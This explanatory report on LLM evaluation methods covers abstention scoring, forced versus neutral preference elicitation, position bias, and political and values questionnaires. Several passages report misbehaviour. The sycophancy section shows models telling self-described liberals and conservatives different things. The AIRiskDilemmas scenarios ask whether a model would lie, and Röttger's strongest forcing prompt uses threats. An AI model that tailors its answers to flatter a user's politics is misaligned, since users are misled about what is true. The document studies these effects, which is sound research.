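When the prompt states no rule, Claude Opus 4.5 is a distant last on accuracy but second on the penalised score. The difference between the two scores implies that it got 30% of the questions wrong and declined to answer 33%. When it is told to always answer, its accuracy is within 3 or 4 points of GPT-5's and Grok 4's, so most of the gap came from declining to answer. When the prompt states the penalty, GPT-5 and Grok 4 also decline more often, and Claude Opus 4.5 is last again.

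Its second place therefore depended partly on how cautious it is by default. That default matters to ordinary users, who rarely tell a model what confidence they require, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It matters less to a developer who can put a rule in the prompt. The differences between the lower three models are also small, and Kalai and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study as a controlled comparison of models.

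### Why coverage and accuracy belong together

Accuracy on the answered questions can be high because a model knows a lot or because it answers only the easiest questions. In Moon's study, models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, and 82% of those answers were right. Moon also had a program make the decision instead, counting a model's answer only if its estimated probability of being right was above the threshold. The program accepted answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. Although its accuracy was lower, the program gave right answers to about 33% of all questions, compared with only about 6% when the models decided, and it had the higher score at that threshold.

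The program's advantage depended on estimating the probabilities from similar questions with known answers. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than if it had declined every question.

Coverage alone is just as easy to misread. It can be low because the model can't answer the questions, because it declines questions it could answer, or because the prompt encourages declining. A forced run on the same questions helps to tell these apart. GPT-5-mini had 37% coverage on SimpleQA, and in the forced run it correctly answered few of the questions it had declined, so abstaining had withheld few correct answers.

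Another advantage of a forced score is that it doesn't depend on how an abstention rule is worded. But to find out how far someone can trust the answers a model gives when it could decline, the tester has to give it that option. The tester then has to report coverage, accuracy on the answered questions, and the exact wording of the prompt. Where possible, the tester should also vary the penalty for wrong answers, because a model that declines the same share of questions at every penalty isn't adjusting for the risk.

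## Forced choices between preferences

Researchers measure a model's preferences by asking it to choose one outcome from each of many pairs, then combining its choices into a ranking or a numerical scale. The result can depend on whether the model is allowed to give a neutral reply such as "equal" or "it depends".

### From pairwise choices to a scale

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank things from pairwise comparisons, gives every outcome a utility u and assumes that

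P(i over j) = exp(uᵢ)/(exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

In the formula, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their utilities. If a language model picks a new library over a new playground 75% of the time, the library's utility is higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. If it also picks the playground over a new bench 75% of the time, the formula predicts that it will pick the library over the bench 90% of the time, because multiplying the two odds of 3 to 1 gives 9 to 1. If it instead picks the library over the bench only half the time, no single utility scale fits all three results.

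Random-utility models explain where such a formula could come from. They assume that the chooser adds random noise to each utility on every occasion and takes the outcome with the higher total. Noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's model, the same comparison of two noisy impressions as in the experiment with two sounds:

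P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ is the spread of its noise.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used Thurstone's model in *Utility Engineering*. According to Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Mazeika's team collected forced choices between about 500 outcomes from 23 language models, fitted utilities to those choices and treated the remaining inconsistencies as noise. The team concluded that models have coherent value systems, and that coherence increases with scale. The preferences were largely transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually also preferred A to C. They also held when the questions were reworded or translated into seven languages, and when the options were relabelled. From the fitted utilities, the team calculated exchange rates, such as how many units of one outcome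 a model would trade for one unit of another.

A good fit is weaker evidence of values than it may seem. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the rule by which a language model samples its next token is a random-utility model. The model computes a score u for each token, called a logit, and the odds of "A" against "B" are exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Any single prompt therefore yields a set of "utilities", even if the options are nonsense. We can only test whether a model has preferences across prompts, by checking whether the same utilities also predict its choices when the options are reordered, reworded or shown beside other alternatives.

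### How a 51% leaning becomes a full win

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 51% and "B" 49%, so the difference in utility is ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04. At a temperature of 1, it picks A 51% of the time. At 0.1 it picks A 60% of the time, and at 0.01 about 98%. Testers often set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable answer, in this case A.

The next table shows how this affects a ranking. Two invented models both prefer the library to the playground and the playground to the bench, one by 51% to 49% and the other by 95% to 5%. The table gives the share of its comparisons that each outcome wins.

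| Outcome | Weak leanings, sampled | Strong leanings, sampled | Either model at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 51.5% | 97% | 100% |
| Playground | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bench | 48.5% | 3% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the two models give the same answer every time, so repeating the question can't distinguish them. Sampling would reveal the difference, but measuring a share near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 replies. Reading the probabilities of the two letters takes far less computation, where the developer makes them available.

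A win at temperature zero can therefore mean at least three things. It may reveal a weak preference, which is an advantage of forced choice if the tester wants to know how the model breaks a near-tie. The model may be indifferent, in which case a trivial difference in the logits turns into a place in the ranking. Or the win may be an artefact of the order or wording of the options. Swapping the options helps to tell these apart, as these invented probabilities of picking the library show:

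| Explanation | Library listed first | Library listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | 58% | 54% | 56% |
| Indifference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Position bias | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A tester who presents the options only in the first order, at temperature zero, will record a win for the library in the first and last rows, and possibly in the middle one. To detect an effect of the wording, the tester also has to rephrase the question. Adding a neutral option doesn't reliably distinguish a weak preference from indifference, since a model may reasonably reply "equal" in both cases.

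### Stated and revealed values

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how neutral options affect the match between stated and revealed preferences. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity, which Chiu and colleagues had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

For the stated preferences, a model had to say which of two values should take priority in general. The researchers paired every value with every other, in both orders and in five wordings, and ranked the values by how often the model chose them.

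For the revealed preferences, they used 3,000 scenarios from AIRiskDilemmas, also by Chiu and colleagues. Its creators started from 1,040 short questions, such as whether the model would lie to save a sick child, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each one into ten detailed dilemmas. In one, the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial and chooses between two actions. A language model has labelled the values that support each action. Truthfulness might support reporting a lie, while protection and care might support letting the lie continue to save a life.

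Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. Mahajan and colleagues turned these wins and losses into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Elo is a version of the Bradley-Terry model that updates ratings after each comparison, and the winner gains more points if the formula gave it a low chance of winning. Several values can win or lose together, as protection and care do in the example, so a value's rating depends partly on which other values tend to accompany it.

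The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Unrelated rankings of 16 values give 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

They used three combinations of protocols, all at temperature zero:

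| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | ρ varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Forced | ρ rose in general, and to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Neutral replies allowed | ρ was near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places, and 0.7 means they differ by between three and four. In the second combination, the two rankings also tended to match better for more capable models (ρ = 0.58 across the 16 models with a capability score, p = 0.02). The other two combinations showed no such relationship, so the choice of protocol could determine whether capable models appear to act on their stated values.

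Models chose a neutral option, "equal" or "depends", in between 48% and 100% of their stated replies. In the dilemmas, Llama models mostly continued to pick an action, while versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model almost always gave neutral replies.

### The effect of excluding neutral replies

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral replies out of both rankings. Suppose that each value takes part in 150 stated comparisons, and two of them get these results:

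| Value | Wins | Losses | Neutral | Win rate without neutral replies | Win rate with neutral replies as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 9 | 1 | 140 | 90% | 53% |
| Truthfulness | 80 | 40 | 30 | 67% | 63% |

Privacy ranks first if the tester excludes neutral replies, and truthfulness ranks first if each neutral reply counts as half a win. Excluding neutral replies measures how often a value wins when the model chooses, while counting them as half-wins also reflects how often the model chooses. Mahajan and colleagues defend excluding neutral replies because keeping them would create many ties, but they conclude that researchers should model these replies explicitly instead of discarding them. Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model do this.

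Excluding neutral replies can raise the correlation when only the stated-preference questions allow them. Many forced choices between abstract values are probably near-ties that add noise to the stated ranking, and the neutral options remove them. Some of the increase may also come from an apparent change in the questions' wording. The forced baseline follows Chiu and colleagues' protocol, which asks which value is "more important to uphold", while the new questions ask which should take priority when the two conflict.

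When the dilemmas also allow neutral replies, the same exclusion can push the correlation toward zero. If a model gives a neutral reply to 95% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 are left for ranking 16 values, so the ranking will be noisy and will correlate weakly with anything. The researchers dropped models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but kept others that made very few choices. A correlation near zero is therefore poor evidence that a model acts against its stated values.

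The results also offer some support for forced choice. Llama 3.1 405B's forced choices in the dilemmas produced a ranking that correlated at 0.7 with its stated one. This would be very unlikely if it had picked its actions arbitrarily, so the choices must contain information about its priorities. Mahajan and colleagues didn't test the remaining combination of forced stated preferences and neutral replies to the dilemmas, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

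"It depends" also differs from "equal". Someone who says that it depends on the situation whether privacy matters more than security may have a strong view in every actual situation. Counting "it depends" as a lack of preference makes more sense when the question describes a detailed dilemma than when it only names two values without context.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own value ranking in its instructions and told it always to follow the higher-ranked value. This didn't reliably improve the match between the models' stated values and their actions, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. Forced choices between abstract values, even with the near-ties removed, therefore don't give a model rules it can simply apply.

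### Preferences that survive a neutral option

Some preferences change little when the model is allowed to decline to choose. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or thing, and asked which fact was right. They attributed some tables to a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. They invented all the sources and facts, so the models could not have learned the answer beforehand.

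The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added the sources. If a model gives one of two nationalities a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the other, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes preferences for the facts themselves. The researchers also showed every conflict in both orders. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. In the combined ranking for all the models, governments came first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last.

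Schuster and colleagues then added the option "Can't be answered", and 11 of the 13 models kept their order from the forced choice. This is good evidence that forcing a choice did not create the order. However, when the tables had no sources, eight models gave the new option a probability below 10%, although it was arguably the only correct answer. For them, adding the option barely relaxed the constraint. The other five gave it between 20% and 59%, and at least three must have kept their order.

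Schuster and colleagues also score answers differently from Mahajan and colleagues, who record only the top answer and exclude neutral replies. Suppose a model gives "Can't be answered" a probability of 60%, one fact 25% and the other 15%. Recording only the top answer would not show which fact the model favors. Schuster and colleagues read the probabilities, so they could still use the difference between 25% and 15%.

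Adding a neutral option left the order of preferences intact, but other changes to the prompt affected the preferences. When the researchers repeated the social media user's table word for word, all 13 models favoured the repeated fact over the government's. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. Across 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, the direct question produced a stronger preference in the same direction as the conflicts in 139 and a significant preference in the opposite direction in 38.

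### Social bias with and without a way out

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between demographic groups. In a toy example, a school needs a mathematics teacher, and the model has to choose between Mary and James. In the isolated version, the model judges whether the school should hire Mary in one prompt and James in another. The main measure is the parity gap, the difference between how often the model favours each group. It is 0% if the model treats them equally and 100% if it always favours the same one.

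The gap was usually much larger in direct comparisons. A model that would hire either candidate can answer yes to both separate questions, and only a comparison shows which one it favours when it has to choose. The larger gap therefore doesn't mean that comparing creates the preference. On the benchmark most like the hiring example, models tended to favour women.

The researchers then added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option and calculated the gap from the remaining definite answers. They conclude that these closely mirror the forced ones. The results for Llama 3.1 70B on gender show where this holds:

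| Benchmark and type of question | Neutral replies | Gap when forced | Gap among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: which association is more unusual | 2.2% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| RedditBias: which association is more unusual | 19.9% | 74.6% | 80.4% |
| DecodingTrust: who is more likely to have written a toxic sentence | 24.4% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| DiscrimEvalGen: who should receive a benefit | 91.9% | 77.4% | 32.6% |
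| BBQ: who fits a description when the text doesn't say | 92.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% |

The gap stayed about the same or grew when the model rarely chose the neutral option, and it shrank considerably when the model chose it most of the time. BBQ is a clear exception to the general conclusion, because the gap fell by more than five points in nine of the ten main models. Those figures are based on few answers, since some models gave a definite reply to less than 1% of the BBQ questions. On DiscrimEvalGen, the gap fell a lot for some models and rose for others.

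The neutral option thus removed some of the measured bias, but not reliably. If a model declines 92% of the questions but favours one group in the rest, its high rate of neutral replies would hide that preference. The questions about unusual associations need a more cautious reading, because an answer may reflect knowledge of which stereotypes are common rather than a preference for either group.

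Marcuzzi and colleagues also tested whether claims of indifference were true. When told to answer at random, the version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs had a gap of 62.8% on StereoSet, the same as without the instruction. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B reduced its gap from 65.2% to 2.8%. Some models can therefore act indifferent when told to, while others continue to favour the same group.

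### When the given preferences don't settle the question

A related problem arises when a model has to reason about other people's preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, put the preferences in the prompt, so that logic determines whether a question has an answer. For example, if someone prefers a to b and b to c, it follows that they prefer a to c, but if they prefer a to both b and c, their preference between b and c is undetermined.

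Choices between bundles are harder. Suppose someone ranks four items a, b, c, d from best to worst and has to choose between {a, d} and {b, c}. The first bundle has both the best and the worst item, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which bundle the person prefers. The four models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, almost always chose the bundle with the best item, usually without stating that this was an assumption. They did so even when that bundle contained only the best item and the other contained 20 items.

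Hosseini and colleagues asked such questions in three ways: in free form, in free form with the words "if known" added, and as multiple choice with an option to answer that there was too little information. In free form, the models did much worse on questions without a determined answer than on matched questions that had one. The added words helped on some tasks, and the multiple-choice option produced the largest gains. A list of options can therefore help a model recognise that the answer is undetermined, if the list includes that possibility. On one type of question, though, the option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the undetermined cases but led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose it even when the preferences did determine the answer.

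This experiment has correct answers, unlike tests of a model's own preferences. It shows that models often supply a preference they weren't given and that the format affects how often they do so, but not whether they are indifferent when they choose for themselves.

### Position bias between identical options

Buchanan and Foster measured position bias directly by offering a choice between two identical investment portfolios. They tested 12 models that answered with a single token and no reasoning. Their reflexivity index compares the probabilities of the two letters:

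R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)|/(P(A) + P(B))

The score ranges from 0, when a model always picks the same letter, to 1, when it picks both equally often. The average was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. It was 0.009 for GPT-4o, 0.001 for Qwen3 14B and 0.000 for Gemma 4 31B, so these models nearly always chose one letter. All but one of the open models favoured the first option.

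Such a model can still have real preferences. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, all 12 models gave it the higher probability. Their choices among three portfolios were also nearly always transitive, and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers corrected for position in these tests by asking each question in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. If option A leads by 3.2 in one order and by 2.4 after the swap, the model picks A both times, but its preference for the portfolio that was listed as A first is only (3.2 − 2.4)/2 = 0.4. Without the position bias, the model would choose that portfolio 60% of the time.

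This matters most when two options are close in value. A bias of 2.8 logits, as in this example, decides every comparison where the utilities differ by less than that. A tester who asks in both orders and counts wins at temperature zero will record such pairs as ties, while a tester who asks in only one order will record a preference for whichever option was listed first.

The models did less well when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding it should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4. The order of preference was fairly stable, but the strength of the preferences was not, which is a problem for calculating exchange rates from them.

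The researchers also showed that the method can recover a known preference. They described a portfolio's utility as V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0045, then estimated a β of 0.00456 from its choices on new portfolios. The training also raised its reflexivity index to 0.987. Forced choice worked well here because the options had only two numerical properties, which made the choice much simpler than one between privacy and justice.

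### What changes when the model reasons first

Buchanan and Foster say they measure the default preference a model has before it reasons. Other researchers let models reason before choosing, but they hold different things fixed.

| Study | What varies | What stays the same | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcuzzi and colleagues | An instruction to reason step by step | Scenarios, groups and use of both orders | The direct-answer prompt also ends with "My answer would be:" |
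| Ajayi and colleagues | Whether thinking is on | Outcomes, comparisons and use of both orders | The wording of the prompt |
| Trhlik and colleagues | The writing task around the choice | Options, use of both orders and room to reason | Tone, audience and point of view |

In Marcuzzi and colleagues' direct comparisons, reasoning generally increased the parity gap. On StereoSet, the gap was 43% without reasoning and 61% with it for Llama 3.1 70B, and 0% without reasoning and 65% with it for gpt-oss-120B. Reasoning also made the gap more consistent across 54 versions of the prompt. The researchers conclude that reasoning reinforces social bias.

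Position bias could also explain part of this. A model that always picks "A" favours each group equally often when the tester presents the options in both orders, so its parity gap is zero. If models depend more on position when they answer immediately, reasoning could increase the gap by making them respond to the content. The gap alone can't distinguish an unbiased model from one that ignores the options.

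Reasoning doesn't always remove position bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues took replies in which a model claimed to choose at random and checked whether it picked the same group after they swapped the options. Truly random choices would do so half the time. On BBQ, Qwen2.5 32B picked the same group only 29% of the time, so it tended to stay with the same letter. Most other results were above 50%, so the supposedly random choices followed the group more often than the position.

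In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim that language models have coherent values by making outcomes better or worse. If a model prefers a new library to a new playground, it should also prefer a better library to the same playground. If it doesn't, but does prefer the better library to the ordinary one, its preferences are intransitive. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and wrote six variations of each, three worse and three better, so that each outcome and its variations formed a seven-step ladder. They kept 100 ladders after checking them with GPT-5.5.

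They compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each and half the time in each order. A ladder passed against a given outcome if its share of wins never fell from one step to the next. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Thinking improved coherence at every size, and the smallest model with thinking was more coherent than the largest without it. The full-sized model was less coherent than the mini version both with and without thinking, which counts against the claim that coherence increases with scale. The prompt also changed, so thinking may not account for all of the improvement.

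A single small dip in win rate fails a ladder, even if the model's choices follow the improvements overall. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so a pass rate of 25% is still far above chance. But a ladder also passes if the win rate never changes. A model that always picked "A" would choose every step in exactly half the trials and get a perfect score. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also measure whether the win rate rises over the ladder as a whole.

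Trhlik and colleagues varied the task while always letting models write up to 768 tokens before choosing. The five models had either no task or were working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In one experiment, they compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of conditions for each model and trait, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 tests, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The task affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most and Llama 3.1 8B the least. Even with reasoning, the models gave different answers in about a fifth of the trials when the options changed places, and the researchers excluded these trials from the tests.

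In a second experiment, they fitted utilities to choices between 50 outcomes. The ranking of broad categories of outcome was similar in every task, which supports part of Mazeika and colleagues' claim. The ranking within each category varied more between tasks, and the exchange rates between outcomes differed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, if one task implied that a model would trade two units of one outcome for one unit of another, a second task could easily imply that it would trade five.

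These differences show that a preference scale measured without a task doesn't reliably predict what the model will choose during one. They don't prove that the model lacks preferences of its own, because a model that writes a vlog may be predicting what a vlogger would say. Trhlik and colleagues repeated both experiments with single-token answers and found the same general patterns, so the effect of the task doesn't depend on letting the model reason first.

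## Questionnaires on opinions and values compared with free text and conduct

People ask a language model for things like help with an essay about taxes or advice about a quarrel at home, and they rarely give it a questionnaire. Researchers who test a model with an opinion survey usually want to know what it will tell such users, so they need to check whether its survey answers match what it writes and does elsewhere.

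### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". Their answers place them on two scales, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian). In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options.

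Röttger and colleagues then showed the statements and options to ten models of the time without telling them to pick one. Three of the four OpenAI models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 75.8% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option, and most of the content doesn't fit any of the four options. In 95 replies the model said it couldn't hold opinions, but only 6 were outright refusals. In 63 the model gave arguments for both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side.

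Stronger instructions affected the models very differently. The mildest instruction was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models hardly ever picked an option under any instruction. GPT-3.5 complied at least 80% of the time, and the Llama 2 models complied until the researchers added the threats. A forced questionnaire can therefore leave out some of the models being compared, unless the tester reads the first token instead of the full reply.

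Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, we learn little about it from the side it takes. This is convincing if the aim is to predict what users will see, but less so if the aim is to detect a leaning, because a model that normally presents both sides may still favour one in its choice of arguments.

They next compared the four-option format with free text, using the two models that complied most often. Each statement appeared in ten slightly different prompts per format. The free-text prompts asked for something like a blog post or an opinion piece, and they gave no answer options but still told the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and it matched human labels at least 99% of the time.

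| Number of statements, out of 62 | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory answers across prompts, four options | 14 | 23 |
| Contradictory answers across prompts, free text | 10 | 13 |
| Mostly agrees with options, mostly disagrees in free text | 23 | 19 |
| Mostly disagrees with options, mostly agrees in free text | 0 | 0 |

All 42 changes were from agreement to disagreement, whereas random error alone should have produced some in the other direction. The models may generally tend to agree when given options, to disagree when writing free text, or both. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dentella and colleagues that found that language models tend to answer affirmatively. In the free-text experiment, human readers labelled 79% of a sample of 200 texts as disagreeing with the statement.

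Both tendencies can be mistaken for political opinions. Röttger and colleagues report that the models were generally more right-leaning and libertarian in free text than in forced-choice answers. A model that starts to disagree with everything will move to the right on statements where agreement counts as left-wing, and to the left on the others. Some of the apparent shift could therefore come from the wording of the test's statements.

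The test is more reliable for broad claims. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings of the four-option prompt, but a change of wording could move a model further within that quarter than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent and tractable basis for comparing many models, and cites a finding by Rozado that models lean the same way on a range of questionnaires. That finding is good evidence that the leaning doesn't depend on one set of statements, but weaker evidence about free text, because the questionnaire format could itself cause a tendency that appears in all of them.

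### Comparing models with national populations

Other studies give models the same surveys as people and look for the country whose answers are most similar to the model's. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how stable such results are in five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. In some runs they reversed the order of the options, and in others they asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model seemed to match.

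Khan and colleagues found similar instability in a task that did not ask about values directly and was closer to how companies use models. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the tested models chose between the applicants. Requiring the models to explain their reasons before choosing significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. Having them rate each letter separately instead of comparing two also significantly changed their preferences on three dimensions, though not the same three.

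Khan and colleagues' best-known experiment tested the claim by Mazeika's team that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries, two at a time and in both orders. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale, which has no midpoint. When they used a five-point scale with "No preference" as the midpoint, GPT-4o chose that option in every comparison, so all the countries got the same score.

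Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers depend largely on how the question is asked. Their experiment clearly shows that the claim about unequal lives depends on the missing midpoint. It doesn't show that the model would treat lives equally if it had to allocate a scarce medicine, because "No preference" is also an answer to a survey question. Developers have good reasons to train a model to give that answer, whatever it would do when forced to choose.

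Whether a model seems to resemble a population also depends on how the tester generates its answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The models either replied with only a number or gave a justification first. Libovický also compared answers at temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, with the average of many sampled answers. To measure the distance between a model and a country, he rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

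D = (1/n) Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²

where n is the number of questions, mᵢ is the model's answer to question i (averaged if there are several samples), and hᵢ is the average human answer. These are the distances from the United States:

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Justification first, greedy | Justification first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
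| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the distance between the United States and the United Kingdom is 0.009, and the distance between Germany and Iran is 0.069. Mistral is about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other in one set-up, but much further from them than Germans are from Iranians in another. Taking the square root of each distance gives a typical difference between Mistral's answers and the American average of about 15% of the scale in the first set-up and 43% in the second.

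Sampling reduced the distance in every row, perhaps partly because of averaging. A single answer has to be a whole number and can be at one end of the scale, while the average of many answers tends to be nearer the middle, as averages of human answers often are. Libovický recommends letting models justify their answers and taking at least 100 samples. The evidence for sampling is stronger than the evidence for justifications. When he sampled answers, justifications reduced the distance for three of the models but more than doubled it for EuroLLM.

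A model can also match a population's average answers without reproducing how people's answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across repeated runs for each model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. Any two of the countries he compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while the models were between about 1.1 and 2.1 from the human data. In the set-up that matched the American averages best, Mistral's distance was 1.62. Its simulated respondents were too predictable because their answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's are.

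### Rating scales and short texts on the same issues

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran a larger and more recent comparison of the two formats, testing ten models on ten political issues in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven models have open weights, and the other three are Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and also answered open questions in up to 50 words. Three judge models placed each written answer on the same scale, and the researchers used the median of their ratings.

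For the seven open models, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in grading the texts. On a sample of 200 texts, the judges' median rating correlated at 0.85 with human ratings and fell on the same side in 80.5% of cases. If the human ratings are correct and the judges' errors are unrelated to the models' multiple-choice answers, the correlation without those errors would be about 0.58/0.85, or 0.68. The formats would still disagree fairly often, but less than the raw figures suggest.

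The main aim of the study was to find out whether a model's position moves towards the views implied by the question. In one test, the researchers changed only politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". This table shows how often the change moved a model to the other side of the issue:

| Models | Five-point scale | Open text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
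| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Open text looks more stable here, although the 9.8% could be between 7.8% and 20.5% depending on which judge model rates the texts. In some cases, the choice of model also matters more than the format. GPT-6 Luna changed sides on 20.9% of the five-point pairs, compared with at most 0.9% for each of the other two closed models.

When the researchers built a political assumption into the question, eight of the ten models shifted position more in open text than on the scale. But the two tasks weren't equivalent. On the scale, a model could disagree with the statement "Immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers." In the open version, the question was how immigration does this, so a model that simply answered would appear to accept the claim. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the size of the effect can't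 be attributed to the format alone.

A related risk is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Perez and colleagues, cited by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, found that models often agree with the user's preferred answer and that training on human feedback can make this worse. In their own test, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short description of the user before each survey question. Models gave more liberal answers to self-described liberals than to self-described conservatives, and the gap ranged from 0.61 points on the five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

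A model may also make assumptions about who is asking, which can affect its answers to a questionnaire. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Törnberg and Schimmel in which scores on political tests changed with the stated identity of the person asking, though the questions stayed the same. A score obtained without any information about the user is therefore only one of a range of scores the model can produce, and two models with the same score can differ in how much that score changes when the user is described. The researchers tested the effect of user descriptions only with multiple-choice questions, so it could be larger or smaller in free text.

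### Self-descriptions and replies to users

The comparisons so far cover the same issues in different formats. A model could answer consistently in all of them and still favour different values when someone asks for advice. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines this with eight open models. The models completed a long and a short questionnaire on ten basic values, such as benevolence and power, and another pair on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness. They rated how well each description fitted them.

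For the comparison, Song and colleagues used 104 real requests for advice, opinions or ideas, each with five possible replies. An earlier study had linked the replies to values and traits by asking 681 people how similar each reply was to their own thinking. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each model was to write each reply, then ranked the values and traits by the probability of the replies linked to them. These are the average rank correlations with the questionnaires:

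| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

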